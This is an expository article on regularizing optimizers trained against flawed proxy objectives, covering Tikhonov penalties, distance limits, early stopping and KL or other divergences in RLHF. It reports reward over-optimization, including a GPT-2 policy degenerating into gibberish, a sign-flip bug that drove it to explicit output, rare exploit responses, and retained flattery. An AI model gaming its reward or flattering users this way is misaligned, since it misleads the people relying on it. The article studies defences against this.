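# Regularization that keeps optimizers out of the flat directions of a proxy objective

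## Why an optimizer drifts where the proxy is flat

Regularization adds a penalty or a limit to an optimization problem so that the solution stays near some chosen point. Statisticians have long used it to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data. AI developers also use it because they train against scores that capture only part of what they want, and such a score can keep rising long after the results have stopped improving.

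An optimizer adjusts a set of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, to make a score as high as possible. The true objective is what the designer wants to maximize, but usually nobody can measure it during training, so the designer picks a measurable stand-in called the proxy objective, or proxy. For example, step counts can stand in for health, and clicks for the worth of a video. Proxy error is the difference between the proxy and the true objective.

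The harm a proxy error does depends heavily on the shape of the proxy around it, and less on the error's size than one might expect. Slope is how fast an objective changes over a short move in some direction, and it is zero at a peak. Curvature is how fast the slope changes along that direction. When the curvature is high, even a short step away from the peak lowers the proxy a lot. A direction is flat when its curvature is close to zero, so that even a long move barely lowers the proxy.

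### Slope divided by curvature

Take a single direction and start at the point where the true objective peaks. The true slope there is zero, so any slope that the proxy has at that point is error. Write *e* for this slope error and *h* for the proxy's curvature. As the optimizer moves away by a distance *d*, the proxy's slope falls from *e* to *e* − *hd*. The optimizer keeps climbing until the slope reaches zero, which happens at

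*d* = *e* / *h*

A slope error of 0.1 therefore moves the optimum by 0.1 when the curvature is 1, and by 10 when the curvature is 0.01.

What the journey costs depends on another number, the curvature *k* of the true objective:

true loss = ½ *k* *d*² = ½ *k* (*e* / *h*)²

For a slope error of 0.1 throughout, the possibilities look like this:

| Proxy curvature | True curvature | Distance moved | True loss |
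|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

An optimizer loses 10,000 times as much true value along a direction that is flat in the proxy and steep in the true objective as it does along a direction that is steep in both. Over the move in the flat direction, the proxy score rises by *e*²/2*h*, here 0.5, so someone watching only the proxy sees a modest improvement. Flatness in the proxy does limited harm by itself, because if the true objective is equally flat, a move of 10 loses only 0.5.

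These formulas are exact when both objectives are parabolas and approximate otherwise. A distance of 10 may well be too far for a parabola to be a good approximation, so the formulas are more useful for ranking directions by danger than for predicting the amount of damage.

A real system has many adjustable numbers, and the Hessian records their curvatures in a table with one row and one column for each number. Each entry gives how fast the slope along the row's number changes as the column's number changes. The textbook section *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* uses the function 0.1*x*₁² + 2*x*₂², whose Hessian has 0.2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A slope error of 0.1 in each coordinate shifts the optimum by 0.5 along the flat axis and by 0.025 along the steep one. When the off-diagonal entries are not zero, the axes can be rotated to directions that each have their own curvature,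 and the shift along each direction is still the slope error divided by the curvature.

In matrix form the displacement is −*H*⁻¹*g*, where *H* is the Hessian and *g* is the gradient of a term added to a loss. The sign is negative because a loss is minimized. A proxy's error is one such added term. *RelatIF* (2020) derives this formula to estimate how far one training example moves a model, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) credits the result to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982.

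The inverse exists only if every direction has nonzero curvature. Large neural networks often have directions with zero curvature, and *TLXML* (2025) points out that where training ends along them depends on the starting point and the learning algorithm. If the proxy also has a small erroneous slope along one of these directions, the formula has no finite solution, and the optimizer keeps moving until something outside the proxy stops it.

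### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

The simplest way for a proxy to be flat in a direction where true utility is steep is for it to omit something the designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world consists of several attributes, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The designer's utility rises with every attribute, but the proxy depends on only some. They prove that if the optimizer settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute in the proxy, which would raise the proxy, so the optimizer would not have finished.

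Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The best state puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.07 each and pushes the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1. The push comes from the shared resources here, whereas it came from a slope error in the one-direction calculation. In both cases, nothing in the proxy penalizes a long move.

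The harm from this drift depends on the starting point and on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a world with two features, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true utility. An optimizer that maximizes happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. Utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the optimizer began with 3 of each, but rises slightly if it began with 2 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a stronger theorem, which says the loss can grow without limit, but it requires the floor of some omitted attribute to be low enough. Neth objects that the theorem's main condition excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the two-feature example. That example suggests that the developers who should worry most are those whose systems start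 in a good state, as is usual when fine-tuning a language model that already writes well.

### Policies, reward models and KL divergence

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, and so to whole responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called a policy, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, bases the score on people's choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), people read four continuations of a text and pick the best. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. The reward model is the proxy. For the simpler tasks it learned from as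 few as 5,000 comparisons, so there are many kinds of text it has learned nothing about.

For a policy, a direction is a shift of probability from some responses to others. Expected reward is the sum of the responses' scores, each weighted by that response's probability, so it is linear in the probabilities and has no curvature. Without other restraints, an optimizer ends up putting all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

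Ziegler and colleagues ran something close to this experiment when they trained a policy, with no penalty, against a classifier of positive product reviews. In the paper's examples, the policy continued three unrelated story openings with the same string, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The policy's average score corresponded to 99.97% positive. When they added a bonus for variety, the words varied more but the text was still gibberish. This is an extreme case of over-optimization, in which further gains on the proxy lower the true objective.

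The usual remedy is to charge the policy for departing from a reference policy, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) )

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose only two responses are possible, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. A trained policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Now suppose the reference had given the favoured response a probability of only 0.01. The same trained policy is then 3.82 nats away. Moving probability onto responses that the reference makes rare is expensive. The two distributions do not play equal parts: swap them in the first example and the answer is 0.51.

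For small moves, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance. Moving from 0.5 to 0.55 adds a penalty of 0.005 nats, and moving from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.020. The penalty therefore has curvature, which expected reward lacks.

The standard RLHF objective puts the two together. Training maximizes

E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the reward model's score, π the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy and β the penalty coefficient. For each prompt, the policy that maximizes this takes every response's probability under the reference, multiplies it by *e*^(*r*/β) (*e* here being the base of natural logarithms), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

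If two responses are equally likely under the reference and score 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The effect is just as large if the whole difference in score is proxy error, because the error is divided by β, much as the slope error was earlier divided by the curvature.

### Two jobs for one penalty

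KL penalties are older than language models of this kind. They come from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for deviating from some prior behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to fine-tuning neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies, kept a fixed copy of it, and then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for following rules of music theory while penalizing divergence from the copy. They did the same with a network that writes out the structures of drug-like molecules. They added the penalty because they distrusted the reward. Following the rules of music theory is not enough to make good music, and a network trained only to follow them loses what it learned from real melodies.

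Jaques and colleagues also contrasted their method with Ψ-learning, an earlier method in which the reference was the policy from the previous iteration. This keeps each update small, which is useful because a large jump can wreck training, but the method still solves the original reward problem. The reference moves along with the policy, so many small steps can end anywhere, and the penalty gives no lasting protection against proxy error. For that, the reference must stay fixed, or at least move much less than the policy does.

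Developers often use a single penalty for both jobs, but recent practice has begun to separate them. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalize divergence from a reference policy, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Several developers have dropped that penalty when training for long tasks with tools, where a program rather than a reward model checks the result. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert names the recipes for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3. Such recipes instead limit drift between the policy in training and the slightly older or differently computed policy that produced the samples, because that drift makes training collapse on tasks of 20 or more turns.

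Lambert adds that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. That doesn't mean they are immune, since automatic checks are still a proxy. The success of these recipes is good evidence about stability, but weak evidence about what happens without the reference penalty when the reward is a flawed learned model.

Ziegler and colleagues, who credit Jaques for the method, applied it to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 and said the penalty term served several purposes. It kept the policy varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because people judged only style and the researchers relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

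A bug showed how far that division of labour goes. According to the paper and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing both would have rewarded the model for abandoning natural language, yet the text stayed fluent. The pseudonymous Writer offers a plausible explanation in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, though OpenAI never published the details. The faulty code may have acted in two places, flipping the reward once and the penalty twice, which left the penalty unchanged. Training would then have maximized −*r* − β · KL.

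Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. Because the reward was reversed, it favored this content, and the model soon produced only explicit text, even from innocent openings. The penalty did not prevent this because explicit text can be fluent, so it incurred a much smaller penalty than gibberish. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

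## Adding a quadratic penalty, a distance limit or an early stop

A designer can add the curvature that a proxy lacks in its flat directions by penalizing distance from a chosen point. The simplest such penalty is the Tikhonov penalty, which grows with the square of the distance. A hard limit on the distance has the same effect, and stopping training early has roughly the same effect. For quadratic objectives, a few lines of algebra give the exact result of each method.

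### The penalized optimum

Take a single direction, with the optimizer starting from zero. Let *g* be the proxy's slope at the start, error included, and *h* the proxy's curvature. After a move of length *d*, the proxy has risen by *gd* − ½*hd*². A Tikhonov penalty with coefficient *L* subtracts ½*Ld*², and the slope of what remains is *g* − (*h* + *L*)*d*. The optimizer stops where this slope is zero:

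*d* = *g* / (*h* + *L*)

Without the penalty, the optimizer would have gone to *g*/*h*. The penalty cuts each move to a fraction *h*/(*h* + *L*) of its original length, so moves in flat directions shrink the most. When *L* is 0.1, the penalty cuts a move to 91% of its original length in a direction with a curvature of 1, and to 9% in a direction with a curvature of 0.01. In a direction with no curvature, the optimizer now stops at *g*/*L*.

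An example with three directions shows both the benefit and the cost:

| Direction | Proxy slope | Proxy curvature | True slope | True curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A is a real improvement that the proxy scores correctly. B is the dangerous kind of proxy error, flat in the proxy and steep in the true objective. C is also a real improvement that the proxy scores correctly, but it is gradual and requires a long move. The best move under the true objective is 1 along A, 0 along B and 10 along C. This gains 0.5 from A and 0.5 from C, so the largest possible true gain is 1.0.

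An optimizer that follows the proxy without restraint moves by 1, 10 and 10. The proxy rises by 1.5, but the move along B costs 50, and the true result is −49. A penalty centred on the starting point changes the outcome as follows:

| *L* | Move along A | Move along B and along C | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1.5 | −49 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.455 |
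| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

At 0.1 the penalty is still too weak, because the move along B loses 0.41. At 1 the move along B is almost harmless, but the optimizer stops halfway along A and misses a quarter of the gain there. The best uniform coefficient is very close to 0.35, but it still misses more than half of the attainable gain. Nearly all of that shortfall is along C, which yields 0.03 instead of 0.5. Every increase in *L* would look like a loss to someone watching only the proxy.

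With many adjustable numbers, the solution is

*d* = (*H* + *L I*)⁻¹ *g*

where *g* is now the list of slopes, *H* the Hessian (with curvature counted as positive where the proxy bends downward) and *I* the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding *L I* raises the curvature of every direction by *L*. If none was negative before, none is now below *L*, so the inverse always exists.

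Scientific models with many parameters usually have plenty of flat directions. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews examples from systems biology, accelerator design and several other fields. When researchers fit such models to data, the curvatures of the fit range over many orders of magnitude, each smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor. Transtrum and colleagues call the steep directions stiff and the flat ones sloppy, and they note that with this spacing, *L* doesn't need fine tuning.

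However, they are discussing how well an algorithm finds the best fit, and their reassurance does not apply to a flawed proxy. In the three-direction example, a coefficient ten times too large (3.5) still leaves a true gain of 0.20, while one ten times too small (0.035) gives a result of −1.77.

### Where the penalty came from

The quadratic penalty comes from the study of inverse problems, in which one observes an effect and works back to its cause. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, give the example of inferring a metal rod's starting temperatures from its temperatures at a later time. Heat flow quickly smooths out fine patterns, so two starting states that differ only in those patterns produce almost the same measurements, and the fitting error is nearly flat between them.

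Suppose the rod has length 1, its ends stay at zero degrees, and we measure its temperature at time 0.05, in units where heat diffuses at rate 1. By then, a starting pattern with a single hump still has 61% of its height, while a pattern of five alternating humps has about 0.0004% left. Recovering the starting pattern requires undoing this shrinkage, so a measurement error of 0.001 degrees in the five-hump pattern becomes an error of 228 degrees.

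A Tikhonov penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 cuts that error to about 0.000004 degrees and keeps 99.7% of the single hump. It also erases any real five-hump pattern, just as it held back the real improvement along C.

Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when it has no solution, has several, or has one that small errors in the data can change enormously. According to Benning and Burger (2018), in *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems*, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov first dealt with this instability by restricting the set of allowed solutions. His theorem, which the encyclopedia Thermopedia dates to 1943, is that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer if one knows in advance that the solution lies in a suitably small set. A ball around zero is a natural choice for this set.

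The penalty came two decades later, in 1962, when Phillips proposed choosing the smoothest solution that fits the data to within the noise. Tikhonov's *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (1963) gave a more general version. Statisticians developed the same idea for regression and called it ridge regression.

### The same point from a distance limit

Tikhonov's two devices are equivalent for a given problem. Suppose the optimizer may go anywhere within a distance Δ of the start. If the proxy's peak lies inside this ball, the limit does nothing. Otherwise the best allowed point is on the boundary, and there the proxy's slope must point straight outward. If it pointed partly sideways, the optimizer could slide along the boundary and raise the proxy further. The remaining slope, *g* − *Hd*, is therefore some multiple *L* of the displacement *d*:

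*g* − *Hd* = *Ld*, so *d* = (*H* + *L I*)⁻¹ *g*

This formula is the same as the penalty's. The number *L*, called the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, is the penalty coefficient that leads to the same point. In the example, the optimum for *L* = 0.35 lies at 0.741 along A and 0.278 along each of B and C. Its distance from the start is √(0.741² + 0.278² + 0.278²), or about 0.84, compared with 14.2 for the unrestrained optimizer. A limit of 0.84 with no penalty would have given the same point and the same true gain of 0.455.

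As the distance limit grows from zero, the solution traces a path. *CNAc*, a set of solved exercises in optimization, plots this path for a problem with two directions, A and B. The path starts along the steepest slope, moving ten units along A for every unit along B. At a distance of 0.84 the ratio has fallen to 2.7 to 1, and at the proxy's peak it is 1 to 10. Under a tight limit, the solution therefore moves mostly along A, the steeper direction. The limit can also be an ellipsoid, as in the algorithm that Moré and Sorensen (1981) propose in *Computing a Trust Region Step*, which allows longer moves in some directions than in others.

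A penalty coefficient matches a distance limit only for one fixed proxy. If a developer doubles every reward, a coefficient of 0.35 restrains the optimizer only as much as 0.175 did before, and the true gain drops to 0.395, while a limit of 0.84 still leads to the old point. Where the proxy's slope increases with distance, a limit always stops the optimizer, but a penalty does so only if *L* is larger than the upward curvature.

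Engineers adopted distance limits for another reason. *A Method for the Solution of Certain Non-Linear Problems in Least Squares* (Levenberg, 1944) fits curved models by replacing them with straight-line approximations around a trial solution. If the new solution is too far from the trial one, the approximation no longer holds and the fit may get worse. Levenberg's method of keeping the new solution close, which Marquardt rediscovered in 1963, became the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. Transtrum and colleagues show that limiting the length of each step leads to the same *L I* term as before.

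Tikhonov's penalty has a fixed centre, but the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm measures each step from the current point. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010) calls the algorithm's extra term a "moving prior", which keeps single steps short without permanently pulling the solution towards any point. In the three-direction example, a round with *L* = 0.35 covers only 2.8% of the remaining distance along B. But after 100 rounds, each centred on the last result, B has reached 9.4 and the true result is −43. Trust regions that limit each update of a policy have the same weakness when their centre moves with the policy.

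### Stopping early

An optimizer also stays near its starting point if it simply runs out of time. In gradient ascent, each step moves the optimizer by the current slope multiplied by a rate *r*. Along one direction, the position changes from *d* to *d* + *r*(*g* − *hd*), which multiplies the remaining gap to the peak by 1 − *rh*. After *t* steps from zero, the position is

*d* = (*g* / *h*) (1 − (1 − *rh*)^*t*)

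provided that *r* is small enough for the steps not to overshoot. Along a steep direction the gap closes quickly. Along a flat one, the optimizer moves by about *rg* per step for a long time, so the distance it covers depends on the slope and the number of steps and hardly at all on the far-off peak. At a rate of 0.5, it covers half of the way to the peak along A in one step, but needs 139 steps to do so along B and C.

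After four steps at this rate, the example stands at 0.94 along A and 0.20 along B and C. The true gain is 0.498, which beats the best penalty. No other number of steps at this rate does better, and the decline afterwards is slow at first:

| Steps | Move along A | Move along B and along C | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.428 |
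| 24 | 1.00 | 1.13 | −0.035 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.94 | −6.95 |

By step 24 the optimizer has done worse than if it had never started, and the proxy has risen at every step.

Applied mathematicians know this procedure as Landweber iteration, with the number of steps as the strength of the regularization. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace early stopping to a 1974 paper by Strand on inverse problems and, for neural networks, to Morgan and Bourlard in 1989. They also prove that each point on the path of gradient descent is the exact solution of a problem with a quadratic penalty. That penalty has a separate coefficient for each direction, which in the notation used here is

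*h* / ((1 − *rh*)^−*t* − 1)

For four steps at a rate of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.067 for A and 0.494 for B and C. Stopping early therefore penalizes the flat directions about seven times as heavily as the steep one, which is why it does best in the example. A uniform penalty that held B to the same 0.20 would need a coefficient of 0.494 in every direction, and would stop A at 0.67 instead of 0.94. As a direction's curvature approaches zero, the coefficient approaches 1/(*rt*), which is 0.5 here. This gives a rough way to convert a number of steps into a penalty.

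Deep networks have no such formula, but researchers can estimate the penalty that a training procedure imposes. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat the weights at the end of training as if they were the optimum of a penalized problem. At such an optimum, the slope of the penalty cancels the remaining slope of the training loss, so they look for the penalty that comes closest to doing this. In the three-direction example, the slope left along A after four steps is 0.0625, and dividing it by the position, 0.9375, gives the coefficient of 0.067. Their method recovers the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping, and they also use it to study dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They point out that a close match does not prove that training with the estimated penalty would reproduce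 the original network.

Whether early stopping beats a penalty depends on the problem. Most of the theory concerns least-squares regression, where the error comes from random noise in the data. Ali and colleagues set the training time to one over the ridge coefficient and prove that the expected squared error of early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. When both methods use their best settings and the prior over the true parameters favours no direction, the ratio of the two errors is between 1 and 1.22.

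Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, find a larger gap in prediction error, this time in favor of early stopping. When the true relation is linear, early-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor. On some problems, even the best ridge coefficient does far worse than early stopping, by a factor that grows with the amount of data. This is compatible with *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025), which concludes that an optimal penalty can be nearly as efficient as any method and that optimal early stopping cannot. That paper studies a setting where ridge is the best possible method, and early stopping falls short there by a modest factor, a kind of difference that Wu and colleagues ignore in their comparison.

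These theorems are good evidence that the two methods are closely related, but they don't show which protects better against a flawed proxy. Noise in least-squares data produces slope errors that tend to be smaller in flatter directions, in proportion to the square root of the curvature, but a proxy's systematic errors need not follow that rule. The two methods can also be less alike outside least squares. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, for smooth problems with a single valley, the lengths of the two solutions can differ by a factor of up to 3.4 and their directions by up to 45 degrees.

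### Two directions with the same proxy

B and C have the same proxy slope and curvature, so swapping their labels would not change the proxy, the penalty, the distance limit or the gradient steps. No method that uses only the proxy can therefore block B and allow C.

That limits what such methods can achieve. If the optimizer moves the same distance *b* along both, the true gain from the pair is 0.1*b* − 0.505*b*², which is at most 0.005, at a distance of 0.099. Guessing which direction is the good one does no better on average. With the full 0.5 from A, a designer can expect at most 0.505 out of 1.0. Four gradient steps already reach 0.498, so better tuning could add only about 0.007 in this example.

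To get the other half, the designer needs information from outside the proxy. For example, people could judge a few samples from far along each direction, and the designer could then set a separate coefficient for each direction.

Melnyk and Neumayer describe a related result from the theory of inverse problems, called the Bakushinskii veto. When small errors in the data can grow without bound, no rule that sets the penalty's strength from the data alone can guarantee that the answer approaches the truth as the noise vanishes. They add that such rules still often work in practice.

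Morozov's discrepancy principle avoids the veto by using the known noise level. It picks the largest coefficient whose solution still fits the data to within a small multiple of that level. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the noise level would be an estimate of the proxy's error, which the developer can get only by comparing the proxy with something closer to the true objective.

### The pull toward the centre

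So far the centre of the penalty has been the starting point, at zero. If the centre is at *c* and the proxy peaks at *p*, the penalized optimum is a weighted average of the two:

*d* = (*hp* + *Lc*) / (*h* + *L*)

With *L* = 0.35, the proxy's peak has 74% of the weight along A but only 2.8% along B and C, so the centre almost entirely determines the result in those two flat directions. This helps along B, where the centre happens to be right. Along C, the best point is at 10 and the centre is at zero, so the penalty preserves 97% of the centre's error.

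*The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* interprets the penalty as a set of extra measurements of the parameters, each giving its parameter's central value with standard deviation σ. When the proxy is itself a sum of squared errors in standard units, the coefficient is 1/σ². A coefficient of 0.35 then amounts to assuming that the centre is right to within about 1.7 in every direction, but along C it is off by 10, or about six standard deviations.

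A badly placed centre does little lasting harm if the penalty is temporary. The same paper tests this on a 48-parameter model from systems biology, centring the penalties on starting values that could be about 100 times too large or too small. The penalties still made the fitting algorithm faster and more likely to succeed, and the researchers then removed them and let the algorithm finish on the data alone. They could do this because they trusted the data, whereas a developer who removes the penalty from a flawed proxy and keeps training will head back towards −49.

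How well a permanent penalty protects therefore depends on how good its centre is. If a language model already flatters its users before reinforcement learning, and the reward model gives flattering answers only slightly lower scores, a strong penalty will preserve most of the flattery.

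## Choosing a divergence: which policy changes each one makes expensive

So far, distance has mostly meant squared Euclidean distance between two vectors. KL divergence is one of many ways to measure the distance between policies. The choice of measure hardly matters for small policy changes, but for large ones it can determine whether a response that the reference policy almost never gives becomes common.

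### Why small changes cost the same

KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Write *u* for the ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*). The divergence is

D_*f*(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(*y*) *f*(*u*)

where *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. The KL penalty of the standard RLHF objective, known as reverse KL, has *f*(*u*) = *u* ln *u*. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and has *f*(*u*) = −ln *u*. Chi-squared has *f*(*u*) = (*u* − 1)².

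Suppose the policy has moved only a little, so that each ratio is 1 + ε(*y*) for some small ε(*y*). Then *f*(1 + ε) is approximately *f*′(1)ε + ½*f*″(1)ε². The first term averages to zero under the reference, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. What remains is

D_*f* ≈ ½ *f*″(1) Σ π_ref(*y*) ε(*y*)²

The sum is the same for every smooth *f*, and only the constant *f*″(1) differs. It is 1 for both kinds of KL and 2 for chi-squared, so halving the penalty coefficient for chi-squared cancels the difference. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is an exception because its *f* has a kink at 1.

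Now suppose that a small change δ in the network's parameters produced the new policy. To first order, ε(*y*) is the resulting change in the log-probability of *y*, which gives

D_*f* ≈ ½ *f*″(1) δᵀ*F*δ, with *F* = E[ ∇ln π(*y*|*x*) ∇ln π(*y*|*x*)ᵀ ]

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses the KL case of this formula. *F* is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the training prompts and the policy's own responses to them, so δᵀ*F*δ is the mean squared change in the log-probability of those responses.

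Close to the reference, a KL penalty therefore works like a Tikhonov penalty with β*F* in place of *L I*. But while *L I* adds curvature in every direction, β*F* adds none in directions that don't change the probabilities of the sampled outputs. For example, suppose a response has a probability of 50% under the reference, and its logit is the sum of two parameters. Raising both parameters by 0.1 increases the probability to 55% and the KL divergence from zero to 0.005 nats. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the probability at 50% and the divergence at zero.

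Such free directions are harmless on the training prompts, since the expected reward doesn't change along them either. But a parameter change that raises the reward in training may also change the answers to prompts outside the training set, and *F* doesn't account for those answers.

*F* also gives very little weight to rare responses. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. Along the logit of a response with a small probability *p*, the penalty's curvature is about β*p*. The slope of the expected reward is *pA*, where *A* is the response's reward minus the average. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives *A*/β, which doesn't depend on *p*, so a wrongly scored response gets the same boost to its logit whether the reference produces it half the time or once in a million.

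### The price of a rare exploit

One example policy change raises the probability of a common response from 50% to 60%. Another raises the probability of an exploit (a bad response that the proxy scores highly) from one in a million to 1%. Both reduce the probabilities of all other responses in proportion.

| Divergence | Common response | Rare exploit | Exploit's cost relative to the common response's | Curvature as the exploit's rise begins | Curvature at 1% |
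|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.020 | 0.082 | 4 times | 1,000,000 | 101 |
| Forward KL | 0.020 | 0.010 | half | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.04 | 100 | 2,500 times | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The exploit has become 10,000 times as likely, yet reverse KL penalizes it only about four times as much as a modest shift between ordinary responses. Chi-squared penalizes it about 2,500 times as much as that shift.

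The curvature columns show why. Curvature here is measured with respect to the exploit's probability, not its logit. It starts out enormous under all three divergences, but under reverse KL it is roughly one over the response's *current* probability, so it shrinks as the response becomes more common. If it had stayed at its initial value, the reverse KL penalty for the move would have been 50 nats, about 600 times the actual penalty. The curvature of chi-squared depends on the *reference* probability, which never changes, so chi-squared is a quadratic penalty at every distance, with a separate coefficient for each response.

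### The policy each penalty leads to

At the best penalized policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot help. Reward minus the marginal penalty must therefore equal the same number λ for every response that the policy still uses:

*r*(*y*) − β*f*′(*u*) = λ

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, state the general solution for an *f* whose slope can be inverted and is undefined at zero. For reverse KL it gives the exponential rule from the standard RLHF objective:

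π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. For forward KL, the same condition gives

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · β / (λ − *r*(*y*))

Chi-squared doesn't meet the condition at zero, because its best policy can drop a response completely. With that exception handled separately, the policy is linear in the reward:

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · max(0, 1 + (*r*(*y*) − λ) / 2β)

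Suppose the proxy gives the one-in-a-million exploit a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. With chi-squared at half the coefficient, so that small moves cost the same under all three penalties, a perfect optimizer raises the exploit to these probabilities:

| β for KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared at β/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 80% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% | 0.0011% |
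| 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% | 0.0021% |

Under reverse KL, the exploit's probability can rise abruptly as the coefficient falls. Cutting the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.05 takes that probability from negligible to nearly 1, while under chi-squared it less than quadruples. Chi-squared still allows ordinary learning at these settings. If two responses each have a probability of 50% and one scores 1 point higher, all three chi-squared coefficients let the policy switch completely to the better one.

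Real training is less extreme than this table because an optimizer that samples responses may never sample a one-in-a-million response. But networks generalize from the responses they are trained on, and a response that starts out rare can become common in stages.

Chi-squared has a drawback: it restricts a rare, excellent answer exactly as much as a rare exploit. If the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, the chi-squared policy at 0.05 solves it 11 times in a million, whereas the reverse KL policy at 0.1 would solve it in 2.2% of attempts. Directions B and C in the quadratic example present the same problem, since nothing in the penalty distinguishes them either.

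### Forward and reverse KL

Despite looking like a poor choice in the table, forward KL is better than reverse KL at keeping the policy from losing the reference's responses, because it averages over those responses. Cutting a response's probability from 50% to 1% incurs a penalty of 1.61 nats under forward KL and 0.64 under reverse KL. As the probability approaches zero, the forward penalty grows without limit, while the reverse penalty approaches 0.69. Reverse KL is the better guard against strange new outputs.

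*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses the second kind of protection to keep training from eliminating unlikely but promising tokens. Its reference is a modified version of the current policy, and forward KL clearly did better than reverse KL. The paper explains that forward KL penalizes the policy only for discarding tokens that are plausible under this reference, which is appropriate because the reference is imperfect. This is evidence about exploration with checkable rewards and has little bearing on how to restrain a policy trained against a flawed reward model.

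Some developers get forward KL without having chosen it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a popular training method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Its usual penalty on a sampled token is *w* − ln *w* − 1, where *w* is π_ref/π. This averages to the reverse KL, so a training dashboard shows the right value. But training follows the gradient, and Zhang and Ba point out that the average gradient is that of forward KL. For an exploit whose probability has risen from one in a million to 1%, the penalty pushes back on each sampled occurrence with a weight of about 1, whereas reverse KL would give a weight of ln(10,000), or about 9.2. A developer who wants reverse KL should check the penalty's gradient as well as its value.

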